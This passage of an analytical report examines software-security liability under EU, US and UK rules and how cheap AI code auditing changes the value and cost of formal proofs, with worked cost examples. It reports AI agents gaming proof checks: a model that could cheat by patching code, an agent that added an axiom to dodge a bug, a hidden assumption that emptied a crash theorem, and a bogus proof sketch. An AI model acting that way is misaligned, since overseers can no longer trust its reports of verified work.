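Within those limits, the customer's position is strong. A software licence can't exclude this liability, and the maker can't reduce it on the ground that a hacker did the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and this includes meeting security requirements. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, the court presumes a defect. From December 2027, a claimant who shows a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore be spared from proving the defect directly.

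Makers are normally not liable for defects that arose after the sale. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* lists an exception for defects caused by software, an update or a missing update within the maker's control. Developers of open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds their code into its product is not.

### The defence that nobody could have found the flaw

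A maker can still avoid paying by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice interpreted a similar defence in the 1985 directive as depending on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the maker knew or what its industry usually did. The new directive's preamble takes the same approach. Unlike the Hand formula, this test doesn't include cost, so a maker can't argue that a thousand runs for $20,000 were too expensive if one of them would have found the flaw.

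The defence was therefore already weak for ordinary flaws, because an expert with enough time could always have found the photo viewer's unchecked length. Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in 1995, when it refused the defence to a bottler after a mineral-water bottle exploded and injured a child. The bottler may have had no way to find that hairline crack, but the industry knew that bottles could crack. Software makers likewise know that programs contain memory errors. The comparison is imperfect, because a software flaw is in every copy, while the crack was in one bottle.

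Cheap auditing mostly changes what a customer can show in court. The maker has to prove that discovery was impossible, and until recently a customer would have needed months of a specialist's time to show otherwise. Now an expert can give the original code to a model that existed at the time and see whether it finds the flaw. The expert has to leave out hints, for the reasons that apply to negligence cases, but one success without hints would probably defeat the defence.

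For this defence, the new directive considers the state of knowledge both when the product goes on sale and for as long afterwards as the maker controls it, and a maker that sends out updates usually keeps control. Suppose the viewer goes on sale in January 2027 with a flaw that no available model can find. A model released in June finds it easily, and an attacker exploits the flaw in September. The maker probably can't rely on the defence, though it could have if the attack had come in January. As models improve, makers can call fewer flaws undiscoverable, including flaws in products they sold years ago and still control.

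Models with restricted access are a harder case. A small maker without access to Mythos Preview could reasonably argue that what the model could find was not accessible knowledge. But the test is meant to be objective and give the same answer for every maker, and Apple and Google had access. No court can have ruled on this under the new directive yet.

The defence will remain strongest for new kinds of attack. When researchers disclosed Spectre in 2018, they revealed that processors had for years leaked secrets through a speed-up technique that hardly anyone had considered a security risk. A model that searches for variants of known mistakes might well miss the next new kind of attack. Countries can also remove the defence from their national law, and the maker then pays even for new kinds of attack.

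A clean scan is poor evidence for this defence, because it doesn't show that nobody could have found the flaw. A scan helps the maker when it finds a flaw that the maker then fixes.

### What remains of the American rules

Under a policy that began in 2022, US agencies had to obtain signed statements from software suppliers about how they developed their products. On the standard form, suppliers confirmed that they used automated tools or comparable processes to check for vulnerabilities before each release. This was probably the closest the federal government came to a general scanning requirement.

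The White House budget office withdrew the policy on 23 January 2026, saying the old process had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" (Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). Agencies may still use the form or ask for a list of a product's components, but Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts that this discretion will leave suppliers less certain of what they must do. The administration had already dropped a plan to add the statement to the general purchasing rules (Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026).

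Lipner's *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, written for the industry group SAFECode, did not find the form especially burdensome, because any company with a mature security programme would already have had most of the evidence. The group's main worry was that the form covered only part of the government's own recommended practices. If so, the form gave good suppliers little reason to do more, though it may have pushed weak ones to start testing. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains that each agency can now set its own requirements. An agency could therefore require a model-based scan, but it would have to write the clause itself.

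US federal patch deadlines apply to government agencies, not software makers. Since 2021 the cybersecurity agency CISA has kept a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The directive that created it gave civilian agencies two weeks by default to fix newly identified ones. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares the US concept of a "known exploited" vulnerability with the EU's "actively exploited" one. Neither covers a flaw that an AI model has found but nobody has attacked, however serious.

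Companies can still face fraud claims over what they tell the government about their software's security. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with vulnerable software and misrepresented their security. The Justice Department did not need to show that anyone had broken in, and Illumina did not admit liability. This kind of fraud law depends on false statements, so a supplier that promises little has little exposure, and withdrawing the standard statement removed one promise that a careless supplier could have made falsely. For ordinary customers, the licence disclaimer still determines the outcome of most cases, but in the EU it is now void for the harms the directive covers.

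### The British code

The UK government's *Software Security Code of Practice*, published in May 2025, sets out fourteen voluntary principles for software makers. They include following an established development framework, testing software before release, searching for vulnerabilities in components, supplying timely updates and giving customers at least a year's notice before support ends. A maker that ignores the principles faces no penalty unless a customer has written them into a contract.

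Binding rules have applied to consumer devices since April 2024. Makers may not use a universal default password, and they must give people a way to report flaws and state how long security updates will continue. The law sets no minimum for that period, unlike the EU's much stricter five-year rule, so a maker can comply by announcing a short one.

### Insurers, auditors and bounties

Private rules mostly apply to the companies that use software. Insurers ask applicants about login security, backups and patching, and sometimes check the answers after a loss. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a manufacturer's policy because the company had overstated its use of multi-factor login. Chubb, another insurer, has offered terms that give customers 45 days to install a fix for a published vulnerability, after which they bear a growing share of any loss. This gives customers a good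 financial reason to patch promptly. But when attackers exploit a flaw, they often start within a month of its publication, so a customer could patch within the 45 days, keep full cover and still be too late.

Audit standards often require a "scan", which usually means comparing a company's systems with a list of published flaws and misconfigurations. Such a scan would not have found the old OpenBSD crash before someone published it. PCI DSS, the standard for businesses that handle payment cards, requires an external scan of this kind at least every three months and requires critical patches to be installed within a month. It also requires a review of custom code, and a business could use a model for that, though it doesn't have to.

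Bug bounties pay outsiders for finding bugs, so a software maker that offers them has a reason to look for bugs first. The cheapest model in the Windows kernel search found bugs at a cost per bug of about a hundredth of curl's average bounty. This compares different software and leaves out the cost of triage, but that cost would have to be high before bounties became the cheaper way to find easy flaws.

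The Cyber Resilience Act, the British code, the old American form and the card standard don't require scans with a language model or give makers special credit for formal proofs. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to giving credit, because it lets a maker with an EU security certificate at the "substantial" level skip some outside assessments. Certification schemes have long required formal methods at their highest levels, but the substantial level doesn't require them, so a maker gains nothing extra from a proof. Makers that follow an official European standard are also presumed to comply with the Act. If a future standard included model-based scanning, most makers would probably adopt it without any change in the law.

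### What a maker would buy

| Rule | What it rewards | What a maker would buy because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, sale and repair duties | Looking, fixing and documenting | A scan, and people to repair what it finds |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Reporting | Neither |
| Product Liability Directive | Preventing injury and private losses | A scan, and perhaps a proof for a small, dangerous component |
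| US supplier statements | Documenting, if an agency asks | Neither, unless the agency names it |
| US patch deadlines | Installing fixes | Neither |
| US fraud law | Accurate documents, or silence | A scan, if the maker has promised one |
| British code | Documenting and fixing | A scan, if customers insist |
| Insurance and card-payment rules | Installing fixes and documenting | Usually a check for published flaws only |
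| Bug bounties | Looking, by outsiders | A scan before the outsiders start |

The European repair duty could still create some demand for proofs, because it makes the maker pay to fix future flaws. Suppose a maker expects a file parser to need ten urgent repairs during its five-year support period, at $20,000 each for triage, fixing, release and notices. A verified replacement costs $120,000 and would prevent eight of them. That would save $160,000 in repairs, so the maker should buy it. If models cut the cost of each repair to $10,000, the replacement would save only $80,000 and the maker should keep patching. The replacement would then be worth buying only if its price fell by more than a third.

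## Three views on what cheap auditing does to formal verification

In the last example, a verified parser stopped being worth its price once models had halved the cost of each repair. The same could happen to formal verification generally, because a maker that can find and fix flaws cheaply gains less from proving there are none. But attackers can use the same models to look for flaws the maker missed, which could make a proof more valuable. Makers may also want both, since proofs and audits tend to expose different mistakes.

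### Scanning leaves too little for a proof to prevent

Proving software correct has always been expensive. The usual example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of C in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. According to the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, that is 23 lines of proof and half a day of expert work per line of code. Kleppmann thinks most software makers never tried because the bugs in most systems cost less than the proof that would eliminate them.

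Cheap scans lower the cost of bugs further. Once a model has found most of a program's flaws and the maker has fixed them, a proof can prevent only the harm from the few that remain. But the proof doesn't get cheaper, because it still has to cover all of the code, including the large part that never had flaws. Unless something else makes proofs cheaper, the maker gets more from spending its money on another scan or faster patching.

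Few people defend this view outright, but it fits the security firm zkSecurity's goal for its AI auditor. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 1*, say the aim is to keep an AI looking at the code "until no bugs remain that other AI tools can find". This is a lower standard than a proof, but it could be enough for most makers, since most attackers won't find a flaw that no AI tool can find. The firm tried the auditor on cryptography, where proofs have long been easiest to justify. The auditor found seven real bugs in CIRCL, an experimental library from Cloudflare, including a complete failure of access control in one encryption scheme. The library now has fixes for all seven.

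Scans are also getting better at finding logic bugs, where a program breaks an unwritten rule without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. These results challenge one argument for formal verification, that somebody has to write such rules down before a tool can check them.

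Scans are also easier than proofs to repeat when code changes. A software maker can rescan after every change, but an old proof doesn't cover new code until somebody updates it. Starknet, a blockchain network, relies on software that produces cryptographic evidence that the network processed transactions correctly. According to the security company Axiom, this software had passed an audit, and some of its components had proofs in Lean, a language for writing both programs and machine-checked proofs. In June 2026, a restructuring of the code introduced a critical vulnerability, which Axiom's AI auditor caught shortly afterwards.

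The software engineer Alperen Keles takes a more moderate position, summed up in the title of a December 2025 essay, "Test, don't (just) verify". A follow-up, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026), compares bug reports with proofs. A bug report describes one case in which the program fails, and a person can check it. A proof makes a claim about every case. A computer can check the proof's reasoning, but people still have to check the definitions and the model of the program it rests on, and a mistake in any of them can invalidate the whole claim. Keles is therefore more confident when somebody reports a bug than when somebody says a system is verified.

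The older verified systems earned trust through years of peer review and use, and still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, far more than that kind of review can handle. Some software also has no overall definition of correctness to prove it against. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. There are guidelines and tastes for designing a seat, but no formula.

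Keles doesn't expect testing to replace proofs, and wrote in November that AI had already made formal verification mainstream. Hillel Wayne, who worked in formal methods before joining the testing company Antithesis (2026), likewise sees the methods as different trade-offs rather than a progression from simple tests up to verification. His employer sells testing, but the point is reasonable, since a team that can't say what its program should always do can still learn a lot from running it.

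The displacement argument depends on scans removing most of the flaws, but the first search of Firefox with a language model fell far short of that.

### Only a proof ends the search

Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded the verification company &Truth, says the main difference between scanning and proving is "how do you know when you're done". He says in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that scanning tools find many problems, but their users can never be sure that none remain.

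This uncertainty matters more when many attackers are searching. If one attacker has a 2 percent chance of finding a particular leftover flaw, and 50 attackers search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 = 64%

These numbers are only an illustration. Attackers who all run the same model aren't independent, and if they find and miss the same things, the chance stays close to 2 percent. But a maker can't choose which tools its attackers use or learn how many are looking.

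A clean scan also goes out of date. The auditing firm Least Authority finished an AI-assisted review of software around the cryptocurrency Zcash one day after Claude Opus 4.8 was released, too late to use the new model. The auditors recommend repeating such reviews when new models come out. Testing and auditing had already missed a flaw in Zcash's Orchard payment system for four years after its 2022 launch, until a security researcher found it with one of Anthropic's models. Axiom, which cites the case to explain why it has taken up formal verification, says it was fortunate that an attacker didn't find the flaw first.

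In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report using AI to prove security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app. Proofs appeal to them mainly because a proof still holds when a better model appears. They argue that finding and fixing bugs has inherent limits even with advanced AI, while a proof rules out every attack that would violate the properties it covers. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), on joint work with the company Theorem, goes further and says that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software, that standard defences "are no longer sufficient", and that people therefore need ways to prove code free of bugs. The two companies support this with proofs about 123 open-source libraries.

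A proof covers only the properties it states, so "free of bugs" is too strong. It also doesn't follow that standard defences have failed everywhere. Controls like those Provos recommends still help, and they take much less work than a proof. The argument is most convincing for code that strangers can reach directly and where a single successful attack does enormous damage.

Kleppmann reached a similar conclusion by a different route in December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream, and gave three reasons:

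- models will make proofs vastly cheaper to write;
- code written by AI needs proofs, so that people can skip reviewing it and still be sure that it works;
- the precision of a proof makes up for the unreliability of language models.

The third reason holds because a proof checker is a small program that rejects any invalid step, so a model can keep trying until it produces a valid proof. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to shift to stating the right properties, which he considers much easier than writing proofs by hand. He suspects that the main obstacle will soon be persuading engineers that formal verification has become practical.

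All of these reasons would hold even if only makers had language models, so they don't depend on fears about AI-assisted attacks being justified. If those fears are exaggerated, though, the second reason is weaker than it looks, because a maker that doesn't want to review generated code could have another model scan it and might find that good enough.

Leo de Moura, who created Lean, says in an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that people can accept proofs from a model they don't trust because they need to trust only Lean's kernel, the small part that checks proofs. They can also export a proof and run it through other checkers, two of which are themselves verified. This protection isn't perfect. In July 2026, someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of a famous conjecture. It exploited a kernel bug, and an outdated version of the main independent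 checker accepted it too. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, says the developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

If only proofs can stop attackers, scattered proofs aren't enough, because an attacker can go through the unproved code between them. *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, from the formal methods specialist Galois, calls for connecting them. Galois complains that researchers have produced dozens of incompatible mathematical descriptions of the C language, so a proof made in one framework rarely carries over to another. It wants one shared description of each major language, compilers that come with proofs, and guarantees that extend from the source code down to the hardware. AI may help with this work, but until it is done, most programs will at best have proofs for some of their parts.

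Galois, Theorem and &Truth all have a commercial interest in proofs being necessary, just as scanner vendors have one in scans being valuable.

### Each method exposes what the other misses

Trying to prove a program correct is also a good way to find bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of the company's software kits into formal models, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say such results come from having to spell out a program's behaviour and assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of analysis, but they warn that Cherny's exercise doesn't show that the code is now correct. In the work on the 123 libraries, attempts at proof exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to the Russian news site OpenNET's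 *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, tested whether ordinary AI review would have found the same bugs as its proofs. Monad accepts transactions before it has everyone's latest balance, so it reserves up to 10 coins in each account for fees. The team wanted to prove that every accepted transaction can pay its fee, because one that can't would halt the chain. In the first draft of the design, Monad checked only the sender's reserve after each transaction. But a transaction that Bob sends can sometimes also empty Alice's account, and then Alice's next transaction can't pay its fee. The team discovered this flaw in 2025 while working on the proof. In June 2026 it gave the old draft to Opus 4.8, which found a different real flaw but not this one.

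A later bug crashed a computer on Monad's test network. The team had proved the design correct but not the C++ code that implemented it, and the code relied on a balance that could change while a transaction was running. Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed to find the bug when given the code and an informal description of the design. When the team supplied a formal specification and asked for a proof sketch, the model produced a bogus one. It found the bug only when the team asked it to look for a counterexample, a case that breaks the specification.

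The specification was enough to find this bug without a completed proof. Category Labs now writes the specification, asks models for counterexamples and fixes what they find before attempting a proof. Otherwise, it says, a model can spend days trying to prove something false.

The trials were few, and one result supports the view that cheap auditing displaces formal verification. In March, Opus 4.6 missed another design flaw in an ordinary review and found it only when it attempted a proof. By June, Opus 4.8 could find that flaw in an ordinary review, although its training data may have included earlier discussion of the bug.

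Trail of Bits combined the two methods in its audit of Miden, a system that lets people prove they ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. Miden's core library is written in a new low-level language that had almost no tools for reading or checking it. Its instructions take their inputs from a stack, a pile of values that changes at every step, so a reviewer has to track the whole pile to know what any line does. The auditors had six months before the code was ready for review, and they used that time to have AI agents build the missing tools.

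*Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes the tools that auditors built to examine Miden code. A tool for navigating the code took a few days. A decompiler, which turns low-level instructions into something more readable, took months, and the auditors limited it to the procedures it could translate correctly. They also built an automatic analyser and a model in Lean of how Miden executes each instruction. With these tools, they found that the code accepted one input without checking it, which would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal money from account holders. They also used Lean to produce 95 machine-checked proofs that procedures in the core library are correct.

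A list of bugs gives a client little information about the procedures where the auditors found nothing. The 95 proofs provide that information, at least for the properties they cover, and the same six months of preparation supported both the bug-finding and the proofs. However, few clients can give their auditors that long, and most ordinary software is written in a language that already has good tools.

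Audits also find mistakes that proofs miss. Monad's proof guaranteed that accepted transactions could pay their fees, but an internal review found that the system was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily, a problem the specification didn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes running a fuzzer on a verified version of zlib, a compression library, and finding a memory error in the unverified code that runs Lean programs.

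Flaws can also lie in how verified components fit together. Veridise's *ZKsync Airbender Security* reports on another cryptographic system, in which a formal tool verified one property for 21 of the 26 components it targeted. The tool found one of the system's three critical flaws, and human reviewers found the other two in the code that combined the components.

Formal models can also improve testing. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the formal model and the real program on the same generated inputs. Any difference between their outputs points to a mistake in one of them. In the photo viewer, this could catch the mixed-up captions that ordinary fuzzing would probably miss. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) applies a similar combination to two widely used libraries that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. AI helped write the models.

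*The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, by zkSecurity, recommends a continuous mix of testing, AI tools, human review and formal verification, even though the company's own auditor aims only at bugs that AI can find. That is sound advice for a company guarding other people's money, but it doesn't tell a software maker with a limited budget what to buy first. Much of this evidence also comes from blockchains, where proofs are easier to justify than in a photo viewer because theft is hard to reverse and a small program can control large sums.

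### When a proof gains value

The value of a proof to a maker depends on how many flaws an audit leaves and how likely attackers are to exploit them. If n flaws remain, each with a probability q of an exploit that costs L, a proof that rules out all of them saves

n × q × L

Suppose a program has 20 flaws, each of which would cost $1 million if attackers exploited it. A human audit finds ten of them and a model audit finds 18, and the maker fixes whatever the audit finds.

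| Audit | Flaws left | Chance that attackers exploit each | What a proof saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 5% | $500,000 |
| Model | 2 | 5% | $100,000 |
| Model | 2 | 25% | $500,000 |
| Model | 2 | 50% | $1 million |
| Human | 10 | 50% | $5 million |

The model audit leaves a fifth as many flaws as the human audit did. If attackers are no better than before, this cuts the value of the proof by four fifths, as the displacement view predicts. The proof keeps its value if the attackers' chance of exploiting each remaining flaw rises fivefold, to 25 percent. If that chance rises to 50 percent, the proof is worth twice as much as it was after the human audit.

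The last row shows the two effects of cheap models separately. Scanning reduces what a proof can save, whatever chance the attackers have. Proofs become more valuable only because attackers improve, which also makes scanning more valuable. When the attackers' chance is 50 percent, switching from the human audit to the model audit saves $4 million, four times what adding the proof then saves. A maker should therefore nearly always scan first.

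It is hard to say whether the chance would rise fivefold. A model missed the two remaining flaws, so attackers who use the same model will probably miss them too, and the chance could even fall below 5 percent. But attackers can keep the program and try again with a stronger model, as the Orchard case shows. The maker can also rescan with that model, so the result depends partly on who gets the stronger model first and how quickly the fix reaches users.

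The proof also has to cover the remaining flaws. Model audits find memory errors most reliably, so the two flaws left are more likely to be of other kinds. A proof that covers only memory safety might therefore save nothing, even if attackers were certain to find both flaws. If one of the two were a memory error, the proof would save half of what the table shows.

Price matters just as much. A $200,000 proof that covers both remaining flaws is worth buying only if the attackers' chance exceeds 10 percent, or 20 percent if it covers just one. A $50,000 proof that covers both would pay for itself in every row of the table, including the one that best supports displacement. But if an expert costs $1,000 a day, $50,000 would cover only about a hundred lines at seL4's rate of half a person-day per line.

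## What a proof costs when a model writes it

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) notes that seL4, a verified operating-system core, took about ten times as long to verify as to build. At 220 working days a year and $1,000 a day, its twenty person-years of proof work would have cost $4.4 million, or about $500 for each line of C. The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

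In 2026, two researchers used language models to verify another operating-system kernel for less than a tenth of seL4's cost per line, by a rough estimate that includes their own time.

### Why proofs took people so long

The photo viewer's caption reader is a small example of the work. Once the file has passed the two comparisons, a loop copies L bytes one at a time. A test just runs the loop, but a proof has to cover every L at once. Its author therefore needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before every pass through the loop. Here it could be that the loop has copied i bytes so far, that i ≤ L, and that L ≤ 256. The author then has to prove four things:

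- the invariant is true at the start, when i = 0;
- if it is true before a pass, it is still true afterwards;
- the loop writes a byte only when i < L, so i < 256 and the byte lands inside the space set aside for it;
- L − i shrinks with every pass, so the loop ends.

A programmer can see all this at a glance, but it has to be explicit in the proof. In an operating system, the invariants describe data that many functions share, so strengthening one may require redoing the proofs of all the functions that rely on it.

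Engineers have long tried to leave the tedious steps of a proof to automatic solvers. Users of Dafny, a language built around such a solver, must supply invariants and other hints when the solver can't complete a proof, and most programmers have no training in this. Z3, a solver that Leonardo de Moura created before Lean, helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects. But it was less successful at verifying whole programs, because minor edits to the code broke the proofs, according to slides by Lean (2026).

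Volunteers and companies trying to verify the standard library of the programming language Rust wrote contracts by hand, stating what each function requires and guarantees. By about October 2025 the number of contracts had stopped growing, and they covered only a small part of the library's tens of thousands of functions. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes how an Amazon team then built a tool that calls every function it can handle with symbols that stand for all possible inputs. A solver checks the result. The tool covered about ten times as much of the library without anyone writing a contract for each function, so some of the fall in the cost of proofs did not come from language models.

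### How a checker changes the cost

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Anthropic's Claude Code was new, reports that the tool could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert as its "project manager". Even a model that usually fails can be useful, because the proof checker rejects its mistakes. For example, if each attempt costs $2 and one in fifty succeeds, a proof costs $100 on average, and nobody has to read the failed attempts.

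People have to validate an audit's candidate reports, so in the earlier cost model each finding still costs h × w / s even when tokens are free. A proof has almost no such cost, so its price can fall nearly as fast as the price of tokens. The main human work in a proof is deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus think this, along with choosing the right model and assumptions, has become the bottleneck.

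Benchmarks of verified code generation mostly don't test whether a model can choose the right theorem to prove, because they start from a finished specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a way to generate such specifications automatically for one kind of task, translating code into Lean from Rocq, a similar proof language. The software generates the theorem that any correct translation must satisfy, then grades a model's translation and proof against it. A model could score well on such tasks and still be poor at choosing a theorem for a program that nobody has specified.

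### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

For their October 2026 experiment, Anthropic and Theorem used another source of ready-made specifications, the fuzz tests that open-source projects in Google's OSS-Fuzz programme already maintain. A fuzz test is a short function that passes a string of bytes to a library and calls some of the library's functions. A fuzzer runs the test on millions of inputs, but Anthropic and Theorem turned it into a claim about every input under 64 MB, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

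In the process Lim and colleagues describe, a compiler first combines the library and its fuzz test into a single program. It adds AddressSanitizer and a similar tool for other kinds of undefined behaviour, so that memory errors and other undefined behaviour cause crashes. Software then combines the compiled program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux to generate a theorem. The theorem is that the test ends normally, with no memory error or failed check, for every response the model of Linux allows and every way it could lay out the program in memory. Claude then writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

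No one writes any part of the specification by hand. Some fuzz tests also check results, such as whether compressing and then decompressing data gives back the original, and the theorem then covers these checks too. The researchers can raise the 64 MB limit, but they then have to regenerate the theorem and redo the proof.

The proof is about compiled code because a program's behaviour then depends only on its machine instructions and on the models of the processor and operating system. A proof about C source code would need a mathematical description of C and would have to assume that the compiler made no mistakes. The researchers compiled for RISC-V, a processor design with a much simpler instruction set than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. The drawback of using compiled code is that the proof deals with far more detail than the programmer wrote.

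Sometimes a proof fails because the library has a bug. Claude then patches the library, the software generates a new theorem for the patched version, and Claude tries to prove that one. Claude could use patches to cheat, since the easiest way to prove that the caption reader never crashes is to make it reject every file. The researchers therefore penalised patches in Claude's score and gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. They also logged and audited every patch. Where Claude patched a bug, the finished proof applies to the patched library, so users benefit only if the maintainers adopt and release the patch.

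The experiment covered 239 fuzz tests in 123 libraries, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the same figures. Some of the hundreds of bugs it exposed appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the proofs' total length in its title, while Keles writes of a billion lines. Lim and colleagues say that a typical proof has about 600,000 lines, which would make about 143 million lines for 239 proofs, much closer to Smith's figure than to Keles's.

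These proofs were easier than proofs about whole libraries would be. A fuzz test usually calls a few functions in a fixed order from a fresh state, so the proof covers only that way of using the library. Lim and colleagues think this is largely why the experiment succeeded. To cover every legitimate use, the model would have to find invariants that hold after any sequence of calls, and prove them at the level of machine code. They also say the token cost of the proofs still has to come down, and suggest reusing proofs when several programs share a component.

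### A kernel verified in 102 days

The best cost records come from Kaashoek and Zeldovich's *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). The two MIT researchers used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The work took 102 days, including building the proof framework. They changed little in xv6 apart from fixing bugs, although it wasn't designed for verification.

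Their main theorem describes what a user can see on the screen. If the user types "echo hello world", for example, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. For this to be true, the kernel must correctly handle several processor cores working at once, interrupts, disk access and power cuts. The theorem covers all of these, as well as the command-line programs involved.

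The development has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or 240 for each line of the kernel, which is ten times seL4's ratio. Tools generated about a fifth of those lines and agents wrote the rest. People don't need to read most of it, because the theorem's meaning depends only on about 4,600 lines of definitions, the standard RISC-V model and the program files. If an agent wrote a wrong specification for one function, that specification wouldn't fit the proofs of the functions that call it, and Rocq would reject the final theorem.

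The researchers paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus rent for several servers. A company that pays by the token would pay much more. The table shows what their recorded usage would cost at spring 2026 prices for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the tokens were cached, meaning the model had already processed the same text, and are priced at an assumed tenth of the normal rate.

| Tokens | Number | Price per million | Cost |
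|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 235.3 million | $25 | $5,900 |
| Read for the first time | 2.5 billion | $5 | $12,500 |
| Read from the cache | 171.8 billion | $0.50 | $85,900 |
| Total | | | about $104,000 |

The total is only a rough guide, because about 9 percent of the sessions are missing from the records and the researchers used both stronger and weaker models, which have different prices. Even so, the list price is probably more than thirty times what they paid.

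The two researchers' own time was at least as important. They typed 6,058 prompts containing about 160,000 words, roughly three times the length of their paper. Most prompts were short requests to finish a particular proof, but they used the long ones to settle the design. If both had worked full time on weekdays, they would have spent about 146 working days, or $146,000 at $1,000 a day. Adding the cost of the tokens brings the total to $250,000, or about $38 per line of code, compared with $500 for seL4.

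A typical company would probably pay more than $38, because few have staff with comparable experience of operating systems and proofs. But about a fifth of the Rocq code that agents wrote is not specific to xv6, so a second project could reuse it. Zeldovich also co-wrote Anthropic's post on the 123 libraries.

### What the researchers still had to do

Claude was good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but poor at inventing useful abstractions. When it worked on the file system, it described everything in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, and the specifications became so long and fragile that it could not finish the proofs. It completed them after the researchers made it define files, directories and a directory tree first.

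Several times an agent kept adding lemmas and special cases for days without getting closer to a proof. The researchers usually had to throw the work away and start again with a more precise goal, and three parts of the project took three attempts. One agent spent about two days revising a flawed design for the part of the kernel that keeps copies of disk blocks in memory. Two other agents then reviewed the design, and the three exchanged about ten versions in a few hours. The first agent then finished the proofs in about two hours.

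The checker doesn't test whether a theorem is worth proving. One agent failed to notice a bug in xv6 and got around it by changing the code and adding an axiom, which is an assumption that Rocq accepts without proof. Rocq can list the axioms behind a theorem, so people can catch this kind of shortcut if they check the list. The theorem that files survive a crash had a more serious problem. It assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every reboot, so it proved nothing about real crashes. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether they could archive the finished projects.

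They corrected the theorem, but a less careful team could easily have published the empty version. A maker that buys a proof therefore also has to pay someone to read the theorem and its assumptions.

### Ordinary processors and new programs

Most people run software on x86 or ARM processors, so proofs about RISC-V programs don't directly cover the versions they use. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 began work on x86 in mid-September 2026. By 30 October they had published a Lean proof about a complete run of a small Linux program, from launch to exit (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind for an x86 program that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems.

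Much of the extra work comes from glibc. Before its own code starts, an ordinary C program on x86 with glibc executes about ten times as many different instructions as a RISC-V program with musl, the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used. One of the functions glibc calls at startup compares two pieces of text. musl's version, compiled for RISC-V, has 14 instructions and four jumps. The version glibc selects for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because its programmers optimised it for speed. The proof also assumes that particular processor. Future x86 proofs can reuse the x86 model and the proofs about startup, so the first one should be the most expensive.

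Writing a new program avoids some of this difficulty, because its author can choose a design that is easy to prove. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, the verified version of zlib mentioned earlier, in Lean and proved it correct without human help. One of its main theorems, quoted in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, is

decompress(compress(d, level)) = d

for all data d of less than 1 GB and every compression level. The fuzzing that exposed a memory error in the code that runs Lean programs found none in lean-zip's own code in nearly 106 million runs.

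The theorem for lean-zip is fairly easy to choose, since everyone agrees that decompression should restore the original data. But to use lean-zip, people would have to replace a C library they know with a new one in another language. The approach used on the 123 libraries lets them keep the old code, but gives them a weaker guarantee.

### When the code changes

A proof about compiled code is valid only for that exact compiled program. A one-line change to the source can move other functions to new addresses, and a new compiler version can generate different instructions from the same source. A proof about source code still holds after a change of compiler, but only because it assumes the compiler is correct.

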